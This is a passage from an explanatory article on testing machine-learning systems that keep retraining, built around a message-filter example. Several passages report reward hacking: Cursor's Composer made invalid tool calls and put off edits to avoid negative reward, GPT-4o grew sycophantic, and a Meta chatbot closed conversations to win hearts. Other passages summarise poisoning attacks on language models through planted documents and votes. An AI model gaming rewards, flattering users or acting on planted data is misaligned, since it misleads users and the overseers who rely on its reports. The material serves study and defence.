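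Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise this all-or-nothing choice and use conservative Bayesian inference to give old evidence some weight. Their example is a self-driving car moving from winter to summer conditions, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. On their assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 clean summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't show whether summer is more dangerous. They leave software updates to future work, although Zhao and colleagues had already extended the method to a new version of a vehicle. In either case someone has to justify the confidence figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that for a system that has just rewritten its own rules.

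A tester can replace that judgement with a measurement. Run the old and new versions on the same messages and count how often their decisions differ. This share is the disagreement rate. Now consider a message that the new version gets wrong. If the old version made the same decision, it was wrong too, so the message already counts towards the old error rate. If the old version decided differently, the message counts towards the disagreement rate. There is no third possibility, so

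new error ≤ old error + disagreement rate

If the old version's error rate is 0.1% and the new version disagrees with it on 0.5% of decisions, the new version's error rate is at most 0.6%. A second update that also changes 0.5% of decisions raises that limit to 1.1%. After ten such updates, the limit is 0.1% + 10 × 0.5% = 5.1%, which is 51 times the error rate the original test supported.

The first of these limits is less pessimistic than it looks. Only one version can be right when the two disagree, so the new version can be right only if the old one was wrong. The old version was wrong on at most 0.1% of messages and the two disagree on 0.5%, so the new version is wrong on at least 0.4%, and its error rate is between 0.4% and 0.6%. A filter that is already 99.9% accurate can't change that many decisions without getting worse, unless the right answers have changed since the test.

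The practical attraction is that nobody has to know the right answers. Both versions can process 10,000 messages in seconds, and comparing two outputs needs no oracle. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) used this to make the testing of new models cheaper, on the assumption that unlabelled data is cheap and labels are expensive. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, traces the idea back to papers of 2004 and 2005, and measured how far various updates change a classifier:

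| Update | Median disagreement rate | Median rise in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on 90% of the data | 0.05% | 0.00 |
| Retraining with 10% of labels corrupted | 0.51% | 0.05 |
| Retraining with 30% of labels corrupted | 1.52% | 0.84 |
| Aggressive compression of the final layer | 15.08% | 14.14 |

The bound is useful for the first row, because at 0.05% an update, the filter's limit would take 18 updates to reach 1%. In the second row, most of the disagreement did no net harm, so the bound would greatly overstate the damage. In the last row, nearly all of it was harmful. These results come from a preprint by a single author, but the inequality does not depend on them. Among the small language models that Balachandran fine-tuned, some pairs disagreed on as much as 31% of inputs, which makes the bound nearly useless. It is no use for a chatbot's free text if any difference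 in wording counts as disagreement, because two versions will phrase almost every answer differently.

### Sampling error and long chains

The tester measures disagreement on a sample, so the measured rate has a margin of error. If the versions differ on 50 of 10,000 messages, the observed rate is 0.5%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 0.63%. The tester must use the higher figure, which raises the limit on the new error from 0.6% to 0.73%. Even if the versions agree on all 3,000 messages in a sample, the 3/*n* rule shows only that the disagreement rate is below 0.1%. The old error limit of 0.1% also came from an estimate at 95% confidence. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in their sum is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

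Over a series of updates, these margins and the disagreement both add up. A tester who has kept the original version can avoid much of this by comparing the current version with it directly. Later updates often reverse earlier ones or change the same decisions again, so after ten updates that each change 0.5% of decisions, the filter might differ from the original on only 1.2% of messages. The limit would then be 1.3% plus one margin, instead of 5.1% plus ten margins. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for AI agents that modify themselves, and notes that it can give a much tighter limit after several updates because it needs only one confidence margin.

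### When the messages change

The old error, the disagreement rate and the new error must all refer to the same mix of messages. Suppose parcel notices from unknown senders make up 0.2% of messages in November, and an update reverses the filter's decision on every one of them. The tester measures a disagreement rate of 0.2% and concludes that the update can have done little harm. In December, these notices make up 30% of messages. The two versions now disagree on 30% of messages, and if the new decisions are wrong, the updated filter is wrong on all of those messages.

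The tester can measure disagreement again on December's messages without any labels. The old version's error is harder to update, because its clean record came from November and only new judgements can replace that record. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) proposes a way to estimate the error without new judgements. The method searches for a second model that agrees with the first on the old data and disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data, then uses the gap to estimate how much worse the first model might have become. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that if the search misses the largest gap, the resulting error bound will be too low and the true error may exceed it.

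Drift also makes the sampling margins less reliable. Balachandran's 95% intervals for the change in error should miss the true change at most 5% of the time. They missed it in 6.3% of trials when the data drifted gradually and in 15.6% when the data changed in sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs lowered these rates to 0.01% and 6.5%, but it discarded older data.

Comparing versions cannot reveal that the right answers have changed. Suppose the local bank starts sending genuine payment requests by message, and the filter keeps blocking them, just as the version that passed 3,000 tests would. The disagreement rate between the two versions is zero, even though the error rate has risen. To detect the rise, someone has to judge a fresh sample of messages, or a monitor has to pick up the shift while the filter is in use.

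## Can the part that interprets data be tested separately?

Users correct the filter's decisions every day, and each correction shows what one recipient thinks of one decision. Before the filter can learn from a correction, data interpretation has to turn it into a training example, which consists of 20 answers and a label. In the filter, this part is ordinary code that doesn't learn, so a tester can check it separately. The results stay valid for later versions of the filter, as long as nobody changes this code or the data sources it reads.

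### From click to label

Suppose the filter retrains every Sunday night. On a Friday, a plumber sends a customer an invoice link. The message contains a link, asks for a payment and comes from an unknown sender, so with the original points it scores 4 and the filter blocks it. On Monday the customer finds the message, adds the plumber to their contacts and releases it. At the next retraining, the filter should learn from the message as it stood on Friday, with those three features and the label "allow". Data interpretation can fail here in at least five ways.

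The data may be in the wrong units. The filter also checks whether the sender's account is less than 30 days old, and the plumber's is 10 days old. If the phone company that supplies this figure switches from days to hours, the code reads 240 and returns "no". Nothing crashes, because "no" is a valid result, but the filter now treats any account more than 30 hours old as established.

A value may be missing. If the contact list fails to load, the code must still decide whether a sender is unknown, and programmers often supply a default. If the default is an empty list, every sender becomes unknown. Amazon's *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* advises choosing defaults carefully because they can unexpectedly change a model's predictions. Missing values also tend to follow a pattern. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues,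 2025) examined over 1,100 incomplete columns in public census tables. In 91% of them, the other columns predicted which entries were missing with a score above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Similarly, if the contact list failed to load only on one old phone model, the filter would become stricter only for owners of that model.

The live system and the training job may compute the same feature differently. The live filter checked the contact list on Friday, when the plumber wasn't on it. If the training job checks the list nine days later, it finds him there and records the message as coming from a known contact. Engineers call this training/serving skew, and Google's *Data Validation for Machine Learning* lists it among the challenges in building the company's data checks. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's pipelines log the features together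 with each prediction. A training job that reads such a log would use the value recorded on Friday, when the plumber was not a contact.

The label may arrive late. The customer's click on Monday came too late for Sunday night's retraining. Fraud can take much longer to discover, since someone who pays a false invoice may notice only when a bank statement arrives a month later. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, that correct labels are often unavailable while a system is in use, so engineers rely on indirect signs such as changes in the inputs.

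Most messages never get a label, and the code may treat a missing label as approval of the filter's decision. Suppose the filter blocks 1,000 messages in a week, 50 of them wrongly, and recipients find and release 10 of those 50. If the code labels the other 990 "block", it mislabels 40 of the 50 wrongly blocked messages, and retraining will teach the filter to repeat those errors. Leaving the 990 unlabelled is safer.

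In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart, and counted every message without a heart as a negative example. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so a satisfied user who didn't react counted the same as an annoyed one. They then used the predictions as one of several rewards in training a chatbot. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the predictor sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, and filtering the data helped only slightly. Users also tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The version of the chatbot with the strongest reward for hearts received 28% more of them, but the share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes closed conversations unnecessarily.

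### What the tests catch

The simplest test is to specify in advance which raw values are allowed and reject anything else. For the filter, the test might require an account's age to be a whole number of days from 0 to 10,000 and the contact list to be present. The plumber's 240 would pass, but a three-year-old account would have the value 26,280 and fail, so one such account in the batch is enough to reveal the change of units. The test has to run before the code fills in defaults, or it won't detect a missing list.

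Shankar and colleagues call such declarations necessary but not sufficient, because most pipelines have them and still suffer from corrupted data. A value can be within its range and still be wrong. A tester can catch some of these cases by comparing each day's data with the days before. Shankar and colleagues describe one rule that allows a statistic to vary by a chosen number of standard deviations from its average over the past seven days. Suppose 30% of the filter's messages come from unknown senders on an average day, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. Three standard deviations give a range of about 26% to 34%. If contact lists fail to load for everyone, the share jumps to 100% and sets off an alarm. If they fail only on a phone that 2% of users own, the share rises to 31.4%, which is within the range, so the failure goes unnoticed unless the tester also checks each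 type of phone separately.

December's parcel notices would set off the same alarm, although nothing is broken. False alarms are a serious problem in practice. Meta used to alert engineers when the share of records with a value for some feature fell by more than 30%. The engineers got so many false alarms that they silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method. Its replacement groups related features and compares each day with several earlier ones. On Instagram's data, its precision (the share of alarms that pointed to real trouble) averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

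A tester can find training/serving skew by checking that the features the live filter used for each message exactly match those in the training table. For 10,000 messages this means 200,000 comparisons, which a computer makes almost instantly, and nobody has to know the right answers. The plumber's message would show up as a mismatch. Comparing only the totals is weaker, because 100 messages that wrongly change from "unknown" to "known" can cancel out 100 that change the other way. Neither comparison reveals the switch from days to hours if both programs read the same faulty figure.

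A replay test checks the whole path. The tester records a message, the state of the contact list, the user's clicks with their times, and the features and label that should result. After any change to the code, the tester reruns the record and compares the output with the expected features and label. *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a review, describes unit tests of this form, which state an input, run the transformation and state the expected output. The filter's labelling rule needs only ten such tests. The filter either allows or blocks a message, and the recipient either corrects the decision, confirms it or does nothing. A correction or confirmation may arrive before or after the retraining. The ten cases cover reversed labels, late labels and missing responses. The tester can therefore check the rule completely, although the filter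 that learns from it has too many versions to test.

Somebody outside the pipeline must supply the expected answers. At Meta, a retrained model must do well on recent examples held back from training, but a fault that corrupted the training examples has probably corrupted these too, so a bad model can pass. Shankar and colleagues imagine a new version of the Facebook app with broken sound. In their example, models retrained during the fault adapt to the false data, and their performance suffers again when engineers repair the sound.

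Testers can also corrupt the feedback on purpose to find out whether the checks detect it and how much harm gets through. Zhu and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the most damaging errors that could plausibly occur. It tries different rules for which records to corrupt, such as those of one demographic group, adjusts the severity, runs the whole pipeline each time and keeps the rules that hurt performance most. Corrupting around 5% of the data this way did far more harm than random errors, which are a poor choice for this test because they are spread across all the data. Suppose 100 of the filter's 10,000 labelled messages come from hospitals. Reversing 500 labels at random would mislabel only about five hospital messages. Reversing all 100 hospital labels would change just 1% of the data, but it could train the filter to block messages from hospitals.

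### Cursor's coding model

For the filter, a release clearly means "allow". Cursor, the coding-tool company, has to interpret far more complicated behaviour. Its Composer model edits programmers' code, and the company converts their next actions into a reward, a number that training is designed to increase. The details come from the company's own account, which Jackson and colleagues published on 26 March 2026.

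In each cycle, software on programmers' computers first records how they respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the candidate on a suite of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so several versions can come out in a day. Speed matters because the training method works best when the feedback concerns the version that Cursor is updating. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but Cursor expects the wait to grow as the model takes on longer tasks.

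Jackson and colleagues don't publish Composer's reward. An earlier post about Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, gives a simple example of how one might work. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, suppose that an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

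0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model should learn to show nothing when *p* is lower. The zero is deliberate here, because a poor suggestion distracts the programmer.

Something similar happened by accident in Composer. The model calls tools to read files or run commands, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded those examples before training, so an invalid call received zero reward, while a task that Composer tried and failed could receive a negative one. With Tab's numbers, attempting a task with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, which is worse than zero. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples.

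A replay test could have caught this flaw before any training. The tester would feed in a failed task with an invalid call, expect a negative reward and find no record at all. Even counting the records going in and coming out would have revealed the gap. But the tester would have to work out the expected result from the purpose of the reward, because Cursor's engineers had chosen to discard invalid calls and a test that copied this choice would have passed.

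The other flaw was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer a question. Cursor wants the model to clarify ambiguous requests, so asking is often right, and a tester who looked at one such record would probably have found nothing wrong with its reward. But the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions the model already asked, and its rate of editing would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. A component test might have found the problem by comparing the rewards for asking and editing over a range of clear and unclear requests, but somebody would have had to suspect it first, whereas live monitoring only required someone to watch how often the model edited.

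Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving different versions to different users. It reports that edits remaining in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting time (latency) fell by 10.3%. It gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so the changes are hard to judge, especially the two smaller ones. Those two also measure the same sort of user response that the model trains on, so they are a weak check on whether the reward is right. If a model avoids difficult edits, for instance, programmers may keep a larger share of the edits it does make. The share kept can also rise with little change in the total. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so for the same amount of use the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

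Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users also makes reward errors easier to discover, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate a model that cheats. This is plausible for broken tool calls but less convincing for faults that users like.

### When the data is well formed but misleading

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers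 felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

People apparently did prefer the agreeable answers, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the ratings were corrupt. The mistake was to give that preference too much weight as a sign of quality. None of the tests for the filter's data would find this kind of error. They would also miss a recipient who releases a convincing fraud, believing it is genuine, or a group of users who never correct anything, so that the filter never learns about their messages.

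Hostile users can exploit this through data poisoning, which means planting examples so that a system learns something false or harmful. Fraudsters could open accounts, send messages to each other and release the ones that the filter blocks. Every click would be real and on time, and the code would correctly turn it into "allow". In the filter that changes its points after every correction, a few such releases could reduce the value of a link to 0. Ten thousand honest users confirming the filter's other decisions would not restore that value, because confirmations don't change the points.

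Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in larger models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of up to 260 billion tokens. The number of planted documents needed to create a hidden behaviour stayed roughly the same regardless of dataset size, and they saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A check that raises an alarm only when suspicious data exceeds 1% of the total would therefore become less useful as the system collects more data.

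Ordinary feedback buttons may be enough for an attack. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated users who could only write prompts and vote on the answers. In one experiment, 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led a model to choose a false financial claim in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% before the attack. In general, the planted votes barely changed scores on a standard knowledge test, so the update would probably have passed an evaluation suite that measured only general ability.

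These experiments used small open models with 7 billion parameters, and Hillel and colleagues point out that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. The attack was also much weaker when the models had to answer in their own words. Even when half of 10,000 examples were planted, false facts appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant and appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers after a much smaller attack.

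An attacker may not need to submit feedback. *The Like Trap* (2026) studied AI agents that read and like posts in a feed, which then recommends similar ones. For most of the models tested, agents liked the attacker's planted posts at a higher rate than ordinary ones, so their own likes brought them more of the attacker's posts.

Some researchers are trying to calculate the most damage a poisoner could do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) applies this approach to a simple reward model trained on ratings of helpfulness, and warns that planted ratings could make such a model favour particular political entities or unscientific views. A cruder defence for the message filter would be a weekly limit on corrections from each account. This would force fraudsters to open more accounts, but it would also slow the filter's learning from the honest users who correct it most.

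## Can the learning procedure be tested separately?

A faulty learning procedure can produce a bad version even from correctly labelled examples submitted in good faith. In the filter that changes its points, a tester can check for such a fault by working out by hand what the table should be after a correction and comparing it with the program's table. A neural network also learns by small corrections, but training may apply millions of them to billions of weights, and nobody can work out by hand what the final weights should be.

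In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs like this "non-testable", meaning that they have no test oracle or that finding the right answers would take too much effort. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Weyuker and Martin Davis that nobody would need to write such programs if they already knew the answers. The term is a little too strong, because testers can still check single steps of the calculation and give the program problems simple enough to have known answers.

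It helps to test the code and the training separately, as Mackall and colleagues did for NASA's flight controllers. In their scheme, engineers test a network's software much like any other code. They separately check that the learning algorithm is well designed and that training makes progress and stops at the right point.

### Why faults stay hidden

Learning code can contain a serious fault and still produce a useful model. Suppose a bug stops the filter from ever adding points for a payment request. Users keep reporting fraud, so links and unknown senders gain points instead. The filter still stops most of the fraud but blocks too many legitimate messages, which a tester could easily attribute to the difficulty of the task.

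Noisy data, a poor choice of model and rounding problems can all look like a coding error, and they are so common that developers often assume one of them is to blame (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017, *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*). Their example is Theano, a machine-learning library that had been in development for almost ten years when a user reported a model that kept going wrong in the middle of training. The Theano team needed several experiments to agree that the library probably had a bug, and they had not found it when the paper appeared. Developers usually respond to wrong outputs by collecting more data, which doesn't help if the code is at fault (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018, *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*).

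A good score is weak evidence that the code is correct. In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2011) studied programs that learn to sort things into classes. Developers often judge these programs by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Xie and colleagues concluded that the expected cross-validation result is not enough to show that the program is correct.

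*Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025) gives some idea of how much a performance score can miss. The experimenters made thousands of deliberate changes to the data and code of machine-learning projects. Checks on the model's performance caught about 44% of the changes to training settings, but only about 11% of those that added extreme values to the data and 4% of those that repeated data.

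### Checking the gradient

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient gives how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. If the code computes the gradient wrongly, some weights move the wrong way or by the wrong amount.

A tester can check the gradient without knowing where training should end. For any weight *w*, raise it by a tiny amount *h*, measure the loss, lower it by the same amount and measure again. Then

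gradient ≈ [loss(*w* + *h*) − loss(*w* − *h*)] / 2*h*

Selsam and colleagues use the softplus function, ln(1 + *eˣ*), to show how easily a programmer can get a formula wrong. Its correct gradient is *eˣ*/(1 + *eˣ*), but their faulty program computes 1/(1 + *eˣ*). At *x* = 1, with *h* = 0.01, the numerical estimate and the correct formula both give 0.731, but the faulty formula gives 0.269. At *x* = 0, however, both formulas give exactly 0.5, so testing at random values is safer than testing only at zero, which would miss the error.

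Checking each weight takes two measurements of the loss, so testers normally check a small network or a random sample of weights. They also have to choose *h* carefully, because a large value gives a crude estimate and a very small one lets rounding errors dominate.

A gradient check also cannot show whether the loss itself is correct. Programmers often add a penalty for large weights to the loss, to discourage the network from memorising its training data. One of the faults that Dwarakanath and colleagues inserted changes a plus sign to a minus, so that the program rewards large weights instead of penalising them. The program may still compute the gradient of this faulty loss correctly, in which case the check would pass.

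### Problems with known answers

Testers can also invent a rule, label some data with it and see whether the program finds the rule. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* that *n* possible faults in the data and *m* in the model give *n* × *m* combinations to investigate. Using invented data reduces this number because the tester already knows that the data is right.

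The message filter's original points can serve as the rule to be learned: 2 for a link, 1 for an unknown sender and 1 for a request for payment, with messages blocked at 3 points or more. With that threshold, no other set of whole-number points gives the right decision on all eight combinations of these features, so a filter that learns to get all eight right must have learned these points.

A new filter starts with zero points for every feature. The tester shows it a message with a link from an unknown sender, which it should block but allows. The tester reports the mistake, and both features gain a point. A message with a link and a request for payment now scores 1, and the filter wrongly allows it too. After the tester's second correction, a link has 2 points, an unknown sender and a request for payment have 1 each, and the filter has learned the rule.

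This run includes no releases, so a filter whose code never subtracts points would pass it. A second run, starting with 3 points for each feature, catches that fault. The tester shows the filter four legitimate messages: one with only a link, one with only an unknown sender, one with only a payment request, and one with both an unknown sender and a payment request. A correctly coded filter blocks all four, and releasing them brings its points to 2, 1 and 1 again, while the faulty filter stays at 3, 3 and 3. With a neural network, the tester should compare decisions instead of weights, since many sets of weights can produce the same decisions.

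A quicker test for a large network is to train it repeatedly on about ten examples. A network with millions of weights can easily memorise ten examples, so its loss should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, the gradients or the weight updates are probably wrong. The points filter may fail this test even if its code is correct, because no table of points can fit two messages with the same 20 answers and opposite labels. Passing is only weak evidence that the code is correct, because a network that reads its labels from the wrong column of a file will memorise the wrong labels just as well, and the reversed penalty makes memorising easier.

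### Two metamorphic tests for the filter

A metamorphic relation lets a tester check a training run without knowing what the result should be. The tester trains once on the original data and once on altered data, then checks that the two results are related in the expected way. According to *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software*, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 1998.

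Swapping the two labels throughout, so that every "block" becomes "allow" and vice versa, does not make the retrained points filter reverse all its decisions. Starting from zero, the filter learned 2, 1 and 1 from two reports. With the labels swapped, the recipients want both messages, which the filter already allows, so no points change. The original and retrained filters therefore both allow a message that has only a link, which violates the relation that swapping the labels should reverse every decision. The code is correct, but this learner treats the two labels differently because it allows messages by default.

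A more symmetric points filter would pass. Suppose all its points start at 0, and it blocks when the total is above 0, allows when the total is below 0, and counts a total of exactly 0 as a mistake whatever the label. After every example, the second run's points are the first run's with their signs reversed, so every decision that isn't a tie reverses too.

Support vector machines (SVMs) should also pass. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible. Dwarakanath and colleagues give the formula, which uses the labels +1 and −1. The labels enter the training problem only as products of two labels or in a weighted sum that must equal zero. Reversing every sign leaves the products unchanged and the sum at zero, so the boundary stays where it is and its two sides swap labels.

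The other test reorders the examples and checks that the resulting filter is the same. An SVM passes because it finds one solution using all the examples together. A filter that stores every labelled example also passes. The points filter can fail, as it did earlier when two wanted messages with links arrived in different orders. The order would not matter if the points filter calculated a whole week's changes from the same starting table and applied them together.

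| Learner | Swapping the labels reverses every decision | Reordering the examples changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Points filter that blocks at 3 | No | No |
| Symmetric points filter | Yes, apart from ties | No |
| Filter that stores every example | Only for messages that match a stored example | Yes |
| SVM | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network | Approximately | Approximately |

A tester who expects the wrong relation will report faults in correct code. A narrower relation is safe for the ordinary points filter. Two neighbouring examples that share no features can swap places without changing the result, because neither affects the other's score.

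The two tests also catch different faults. Suppose an SVM's code mistakenly reads the answer to "does it contain a link?" as the label. Reordering the examples doesn't reveal the fault, since the program reads the same wrong column in every row. Swapping the real labels does, because the decisions should reverse but don't, as the program never reads those labels.

### How many faults do these tests catch?

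Testers can check how well their tests detect faults by inserting faults on purpose, a method called mutation testing. A tool makes faulty copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. Tests that miss many mutants will probably miss many real faults too.

Dwarakanath and colleagues tried this on two image classifiers. One was an SVM that recognises handwritten digits, in two versions with different formulas for comparing images. Their tool produced about 50 mutants of each version, but most either crashed or had no effect on the output. The six that remained all took the label from the wrong column. Changing the order of the pixels in every image caught all six, because the program then read a different pixel as the label. Reordering the examples caught none in the SVM version with the simpler formula. Since all six were the same kind of fault, catching them is only weak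 evidence that pixel reordering would catch other kinds.

The other classifier was ResNet, a deep neural network. The tool made 459 mutants, of which 16 were usable. They included the reversed penalty, missing training files and a mix-up between training and testing. The experimenters retrained each mutant with the red, green and blue parts of every image in different orders, and with every image turned or flipped. A correct network should reach similar results each time, but how much variation is normal depends on the network. When they reordered the colours in the same set of images, the largest spread in test loss was 0.1 for one correct network and 4.8 for another.

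The tests caught 71% of the faults across both classifiers. This figure is correct only if the SVM's six faults count once for each version, which gives 20 caught out of 28. The tests must then have caught only 8 of ResNet's 16 faults.

*Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* (2019) criticises this study for using only 22 mutants, and the earlier one by Xie and colleagues for using only 24. Later researchers have tried to choose more realistic faults. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) describes a tool called DeepCrime, which bases its mutants on faults that people have found in deep-learning programs. Panichella and Liem, in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning*, question whether the methods now used for deep learning still match the original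 idea of putting faults into production code to judge the quality of its tests.

More recent work looks for unknown faults in the frameworks developers use to build their learning code. *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (2025) presents ModelMeta, which tests the code that computes losses and gradients as well as the code that runs a finished model. The paper compares ModelMeta with several earlier tools. One found two confirmed bugs by changing the order in which the program stores an image's dimensions, which should not change the result. Another found four confirmed bugs that produced wrong outputs, and a third found none. Such studies can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many bugs the frameworks contain.

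There is even less evidence for systems that learn from rewards, like Cursor's Composer. Of the 144 papers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019, around 120 tested learning from labelled examples and only one tested reinforcement learning.

### When two runs differ

Metamorphic tests compare two runs, but training a neural network twice on the same data usually gives two different networks. One reason is that the program starts from random weights and shuffles the examples. Its random number generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. When Dwarakanath and colleagues fixed the seed, ResNet gave identical results every time on an ordinary processor (CPU).

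The results still varied on a graphics processor (GPU). Dwarakanath and colleagues could not determine why, but suspected the chip maker's software. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes one likely cause. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change from run to run. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Differences this large are rare, but training can amplify small ones over thousands of steps.

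Because scores vary between runs, testers compare groups of runs. Suppose a correct network classifies 95% of messages correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between runs. A single score of 94.7% is unremarkable. But if 30 runs of a suspect program average 94.7% and 30 runs of the correct one average 95%, the gap is about 2.3 times its standard error of 0.13 points, which would be fairly unusual by chance.

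With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Deep4ge* (2026) therefore follows DeepCrime in counting a fault as caught only if the difference is both significant and at least medium in size. Medium conventionally means half a standard deviation, which is 0.25 points in this example. A fault that lowers performance by 0.1 points would never count as caught, however many runs the tester made, even though a system that keeps retraining might repeat the damage in every update.

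Repeated runs are also slow. Dwarakanath and colleagues needed about ten hours for one training run, even after cutting the data to a tenth. At that speed, thirty runs would take about 12.5 days on one machine. A fixed seed can't replace repeated runs, but it is useful for replaying a failure exactly.

### Machine-checked learning code

A proof can cover all values rather than the few that a gradient check tests. Selsam and colleagues built a learning system called Certigrad in Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs about them. Certigrad trains models that include random choices, so each run gives only a sample of the gradient. They proved that these samples equal the true gradient on average.

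The proof exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code that stored intermediate results for reuse. It did little to slow the program, because the computer checks a proof once, during development. On a small image model, Certigrad took 7% longer than Google's TensorFlow for each pass through the training data.

The proof covers exact real numbers, but a computer has to round them, and Certigrad leaves its matrix arithmetic to a library that nobody had proved correct. False assumptions can also make a proof worthless. Selsam and colleagues show that assuming *x*/*x* = 1 without excluding zero lets one prove that 0 = 1, and from there anything at all. Dwarakanath and colleagues object that developers must learn a new language and that the method cannot confirm that they specified the right thing. For instance, a developer could give a valid proof of the reversed penalty's gradient, and the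 network would still learn badly.

George and colleagues take this approach further with TorchLean, a Lean library modelled on PyTorch. They prove that backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, is correct for any network built from supported operations, provided that each operation's own derivative is correct. They also wrote a precise model of 32-bit arithmetic, including its rounding, but one stage of work on a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model, about 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in ordinary Python. Users can run TorchLean on a GPU instead, but they then have to assume, or test, that the GPU's code matches the proved definitions.

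Shahin's *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (2026) describes a program that automates part of the work. The program takes a function and returns its derivative, a proof and the range of inputs for which the proof holds. Given log(3/*x*), it returns −1/*x*, valid for every *x* except zero. It succeeded on all 500 randomly generated functions in Shahin's test, with a median time of 0.18 seconds. But it handles only functions of one variable, and a network's loss depends on every weight.

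### What a regret bound promises

A correct gradient doesn't guarantee that a system will learn well from the messages it meets. For some learning procedures, mathematicians can prove a limit on the total number of mistakes, called a regret bound. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed rule that anyone could have chosen with hindsight:

regret = learner's mistakes − mistakes of the best fixed rule on the same messages

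Take the filter that can set its blocking threshold to one of 100 values. A standard procedure called Hedge gives each threshold a weight. After every message it lowers the weight of each threshold that would have made the wrong decision. For the next message it picks a threshold at random, favouring those with more weight. If Hedge sets the size of these reductions correctly for *T* messages and *N* thresholds, its expected regret is at most

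√(*T* × ln *N* / 2)

With 100 thresholds and 10,000 messages, this comes to about 152 extra mistakes, or 1.5% of messages. Over a million messages it is about 1,517, or 0.15%. The rate of extra mistakes therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of messages grows. Unlike the 3/*n* rule, the bound does not assume that future messages will resemble past ones. But it does require the right answer for every message, and users correct only some of the filter's mistakes.

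A tester can check the code against the regret bound by running the code on invented messages with many different seeds and averaging the regret. An average clearly above the bound reveals a fault, but an average below it is weaker evidence that the code is correct. The bound allows for the worst possible sequence of messages, so a faulty program may stay within it on easier ones.

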